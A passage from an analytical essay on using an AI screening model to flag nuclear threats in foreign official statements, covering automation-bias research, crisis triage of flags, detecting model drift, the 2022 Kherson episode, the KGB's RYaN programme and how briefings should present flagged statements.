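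People can also trust a machine too little, often because it raises frequent false alarms. On the normal day about 200 of the 219 flags are false, so analysts may come to doubt the flags but trust that the screen was right to discard the other statements, which they seldom see.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was hidden.

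In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and people could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right. People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

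How often participants switched answers is an imperfect measure of bias, because it counts people who corrected a mistake along with people who made one. The task was also too hard for most participants. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, whereas an analyst reading statements from a government she has followed for years should know when the model is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that their study was limited because it tested members of the public and covered only one military domain.

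Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

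Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex and other differences. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is doubtful, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice. People who kept an answer because the AI agreed with it were therefore probably counted as rejecting its advice.

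The cadets' training may explain their lower rate, but so may other differences. They got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before chatbots became common. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of today's military. The experiment could not test errors of omission, since nobody had a chance to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

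A brief search in October 2026 found no comparable experiment on intelligence analysts, though there may be some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on the nearest task, data labelling, in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when correcting them took extra effort. A screen should therefore let an analyst overrule a label as quickly as she can accept it. If only disagreements require a written reason, she will learn to agree, so the software should also prompt her for a short reason in a random share of agreements.

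Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate it, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The pressure to accept the machine's answer will be worse in a crisis. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes earlier work in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to attend to at once.

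Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A team whose screen has worked well for months is therefore at some risk. If the first analyst's rate of disagreement with the model falls towards zero, the manager should have someone else label some of the same statements without the model's help.

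### When flags triple

Suppose a crisis triples output to 30,000 statements in one day, of which 60 are relevant. With the same error rates as before, the screen flags 57 of the relevant statements and 599 others, about 660 in all. The team can read 300. If analysts read the flags in the order they arrive, they will see about 26 of the 57 relevant statements and leave 31 unread.

The manager can reduce that number in four ways. The results below use invented but plausible assumptions, which a team should replace with figures from its own records.

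| Response | Assumption | Relevant flags found, out of 57 | What the team misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival | Relevant flags are evenly spread | 26 | Anything |
| Raise the threshold until 300 flags remain | The model gives 45 of the 57 a high score | 45 | Veiled or unusual threats |
| Read senior speakers first | They account for 120 flags, 25 of them relevant | 36 | Minor officials and commentators |
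| Group repeated texts | Half the flags repeat another text | 52 | A changed sentence inside a near-copy |
| Add readers for the other 356 flags | The new readers recognize 80 per cent of relevant statements | 51 | Statements that need specialist knowledge |

Raising the threshold has no advantage over sorting the flags by score and reading the top 300, although it looks good in this table. The analysts read the same statements either way, but sorting keeps the other 356 in a visible queue that somebody may reach by evening. A higher threshold discards them along with tens of thousands of weather reports and sports results, so the day's workload looks normal.

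When the team reads senior speakers first, it finds every flagged statement by a minister but only about a third of the relevant ones from everyone else. North Korea's 2021 campaign began with a commentary that did not come from a minister.

Grouping repeats should come first, because it saves the most reading for the least loss, provided the software marks the changes in near-copies. State media copy official texts heavily in a crisis, so half may be a low estimate. In this example, grouping leaves 328 texts. If she then reads them in order of the speaker's rank, the 28 left at the end of the day will all come from minor speakers, and one borrowed colleague could finish them in half an hour.

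Readers borrowed from other teams cannot help as quickly as their numbers suggest, because they first need practice on old statements. They may also rely more on the model's label, since they have little background in the subject. They are best assigned low-ranking statements that repeat earlier ones, while the regular analysts handle anything new.

The manager should also check a random sample of 100 flags to find out why flags have risen. The sample should contain about nine relevant statements if output has tripled, but only about three if state media have just become more abusive, since only 19 of the 660 flags would then be relevant. In the second case, the manager can look for the phrase causing the false alarms, revise the instructions, and test the new version before it goes live.

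### Signs of drift

Drift can come from the model, the statements or the people. The daily checks catch some of it early. On a normal day, a sample of 200 discards has a 2 per cent chance of containing a statement the screen should have kept, so two such misses in a week would happen by chance less than once in a hundred weeks. If the team plants five known signals a day and the screen normally catches 95 per cent of them, it should miss two or more on the same day only about once in six weeks.

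| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Flags jump or collapse overnight with no event to explain it | The supplier changed the model | Rerun last week's saved statements and go back to the tested version |
| Two misses in a week's discard samples | Officials are using new wording | Read all recent discards by those speakers, then revise and retest |
| Two of five planted signals missed in a day | A fault in the model or its instructions | Return to manual reading until someone finds the cause |
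| A source publishes far less than usual | The site has changed or is blocking the collector | Open the site by hand and copy the missing pages |
| More quotations fail the check against the saved page | A new page format or a new model version | Send that source to the unsure queue |
| A minister leaves office | The list of speakers is out of date | Correct the list and rerun statements since the change |
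| Analysts almost never overrule the model | People have stopped checking | Have a colleague label a sample without the model |

The meaning of a stock phrase can drift while its wording stays the same. On 21 September 2022, Putin promised to defend Russia's territory. If a Russian minister had repeated that promise in October, after Russia had annexed four Ukrainian regions, it would also have covered Kherson, one of the four. A model still using September's instructions would have classified the statement as a repeat. The team should therefore review its coding rules after any event that changes what a stock phrase refers to, such as an annexation, a new doctrine or a new alliance.

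When the manager stops the screen, analysts go back to reading the most senior speakers' statements themselves. For each country, the team needs a list of these speakers drawn up in advance: the head of state, the foreign and defence ministers, the chief of the general staff, the head of the security council and their official spokespeople. A keyword search can cover everyone else. Analysts will miss more of what minor speakers say, and briefings should mention this until the screen has passed its tests again on new statements and is back in use.

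In my view, someone should read everything the head of state says in public, even when the screen is working perfectly. There is little of it, and a miss there would do the most harm.

### From a flag to an assessment

Once an analyst has read a flagged statement, the model's output should carry no further weight. If she thinks the statement matters, she passes it to a specialist on that government, who compares it with earlier statements, military reporting and secret intelligence. She can add what she knows about the text, such as a condition the speaker has not stated before, but she should not add a probability of war.

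*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), which argues for training analysts to use AI, treats tasks that analysts could have done themselves as a separate category. Finding and labelling statements belong in this category, so a person can check the results against the original text, which isn't possible with a model's estimate of what Putin will do.

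The specialist also has to avoid counting one warning several times. A president's sentence may reach her as a flag from the screen, in a press report and in an embassy telegram, but it is still one piece of evidence. She should then tell the screening team how she judged the sentence, for example as "an old phrase" or "a new condition", so that the team can improve its reference set.

The most serious evidence will usually be physical. Perkovich has five questions about what a state does with its nuclear forces, to go with his four about what it says:

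1. Is the action secret?
2. Is it exceptionally hard for advanced technology to detect?
3. Is it rare?
4. Does it involve nuclear weapons?
5. Does it fit a nuclear attack better than an effort to keep forces and personnel safe?

If every answer is yes, the situation is very grave. A government that meant to use nuclear weapons would probably hide its preparations, so an announced action gets a "no" to the first question. On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin and the Belarusian leader Lukashenko attended an exercise of Russia's strategic forces. Cameras filmed it from many angles for European audiences, and Perkovich calls it a gesture.

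Some gestures come with no statement to screen. In March 2022 President Macron sent two more nuclear-armed submarines to sea, so that three of France's four were out at once for the first time. Macron meant the Russians to notice, but France did not announce the move, so a Russian screen of French statements would have had nothing to flag.

Screening can help a little with the third question, because a record of past announcements shows how often a government holds such exercises. It can hardly help with the first two. The fifth is difficult even for people with satellites, because a move such as dispersing missile launchers both protects them from attack and prepares them to fire.

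### September and October 2022

Ukraine's army broke the Russian front near Kharkiv in September 2022 and retook thousands of square kilometres within days. Putin announced mobilization on 21 September, in the speech that specialists could not agree on how to code, and annexed four Ukrainian regions on 30 September. By October about 30,000 Russian soldiers held the west bank of the Dnipro at Kherson, with a wide river behind them and their crossings under fire. This battlefield account comes from National Security Desk's *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* (2026), a newsletter that argues strongly that nuclear war was close.

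American intelligence had also intercepted Russian military communications. The *New York Times* reported on 2 November that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. According to the leaks, Putin had not taken part. American officials disagreed about whether the officers were planning a strike or doing routine contingency work, according to National Security Desk. Perkovich has heard only vague references to intelligence about possible preparations of the weapons themselves.

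Perkovich, citing Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), writes that on this evidence American intelligence agencies told President Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Russian lines failed dramatically and control of Crimea was in doubt. National Security Desk cites the same book but gives a different condition, the encirclement of the army at Kherson, and says the estimate had risen from 5 per cent to 10 and then to 50.

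Many retellings omit the condition, which greatly changes the meaning. If analysts had put the chance of Russian lines collapsing in that way at one in five, the chance of nuclear use by that route would have been at most 10 per cent (0.20 × 0.50).

The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart on 21 October and warned him against nuclear use. India and China also expressed their opposition. Putin said on 27 October that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and on 9 November his government announced its withdrawal from the west bank. The army escaped over three nights, so the condition never arose and nobody can tell whether the estimate was right.

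A screen of public statements might have helped with the less prominent ones around the September speech. It would have added nothing by finding the speech itself, which led the news everywhere, and it could not have produced the estimate, which depended on intercepts and the state of the front.

One of Perkovich's tests of a credible threat is whether the leader has begun to prepare his people and the world for the risks of nuclear war. Much of that preparation would have to happen in public. After Russia lost the town of Lyman on 1 October, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov called for the use of a low-yield nuclear weapon. A screen could have shown whether ministers and domestic state media took up, ignored or contradicted his demand. Their silence would have been mildly reassuring, provided the team was collecting the right outlets.

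Late in October Russian officials telephoned four Western capitals to say that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb. Western governments feared that Moscow was preparing an excuse for escalation and rejected the claim within hours. A screen can't monitor telephone calls, but it could have traced when the story first appeared in public, who repeated it and whether the wording matched. That would have helped someone judge whether the accusation was part of a coordinated campaign, though it would not have revealed its purpose.

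The screen could also have done harm. If a briefer had reported that "threat flags have doubled" alongside the intercepts, leaders might have taken the number as independent confirmation, although the flags could have risen simply because people around the world were discussing Putin's speech.

### The KGB's search for signs of war

Soviet intelligence once built a large system for collecting small signs of a nuclear attack. One reason was the painful memory of June 1941, when Stalin dismissed the evidence that Germany was about to invade and in effect waited for an official statement that never came. Perkovich, citing *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) by the CIA historian Ben Fischer, says Stalin assumed Hitler would issue an ultimatum first.

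In 1981 the KGB, then under Yuri Andropov, began a programme called RYaN, the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Moscow sent lists of things to watch to KGB officers abroad. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. The things to watch included lights burning late in government buildings and the price paid for donated blood, although British donors give it free.

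According to Gordievsky, his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as grounds for more concern. A 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board also described a KGB computer model that weighed some 40,000 items of data to compare Soviet and American strength.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were, especially during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that simulated the release of nuclear weapons. Fischer thinks the war scare was genuine, and Perkovich accepts that Soviet intelligence saw the exercise as possible cover for a real attack. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". But Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses archives from the former Warsaw Pact to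 argue that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise and that RYaN was still at an early stage. American intelligence had also judged in 1984 that Moscow saw no genuine danger of imminent war.

Miles may well be right about the leaders, but Gordievsky's account of the reporting is still worrying. His colleagues had a list of alarming signs but no comparable list of reassuring ones. Lit windows meant little unless someone knew how many were lit on an ordinary night. An officer who thought the exercise absurd also had no safe way to say so.

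A screening team could end up in the same position if its managers judge it by how many threats it finds. It should report offers of talks and denials along with warnings, compare each count with the same speaker's usual output, and send a report even on days when it finds nothing new. Analysts need a place to record doubts about the significance of what they pass on.

### What a briefing must show

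American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and say when a judgement has changed. McMahon (2024), an American intelligence analyst, has examined whether AI can meet these standards. Separating information from judgement matters most for a screen, because readers can mistake a label such as "coercive" for information when it is a judgement.

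A briefing on a flagged statement needs six things. The example below covers Putin's speech of 21 September and uses invented figures for the screen's performance.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Original passage | The full Russian sentence and those around it, from the saved transcript |
| Translation | "All weapon systems available to us" in one English version, "all the means at our disposal" in another |
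| Speaker | President Putin, who can authorize nuclear use, in a national address |
| Label | Condition: a threat to territorial integrity. Demand: not stated. The analyst agreed with the model |
| Known error rate | Recall above 80 per cent over the past 30 days, nearly all of them before mobilization |
| Missing evidence | Whether "our country" will include land that Russia is about to annex, and any change in the nuclear forces |

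The translation row shows why the original wording has to be included with the translation. The Russian word *sredstva* ordinarily means "means", which could include economic or diplomatic ones. "Weapon systems" is a narrower and more frightening translation, and a leader who saw only that version would be reacting partly to the translator's choice.

A precision of 9 per cent means that 9 per cent of the statements the screen flags are relevant, but people easily misread it as a 9 per cent chance that the threat is real. Once an analyst has confirmed that the statement is relevant, precision no longer matters. The leader still needs the recall figure to judge how much else the team may have missed, and the briefing should include the date when the team measured it.

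If the specialist adds an estimate, any condition attached to it should appear in the same sentence as the number. Directive 203 defines terms of probability as percentage ranges; "roughly even chance", for example, means 45 to 55 per cent. "A roughly even chance of nuclear use" would lead to quite different discussions from "a roughly even chance of nuclear use if the front collapses".

The model should not write the briefing on its own. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that assessments written by AI sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. The article describes this as a risk, not a measured effect, but the person being briefed has even less chance than the analyst of noticing a mistake.

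Staff can also end up filling in a six-box form by rote. The Cipher Brief warns that analytic standards may become a performance with little connection to the mission. Busy people are most likely to put a stock phrase in the "missing evidence" box, and the manager can test that entry by asking what new fact would change the assessment. For the September speech, one answer would have been a report that Russian crews were taking warheads out of storage.
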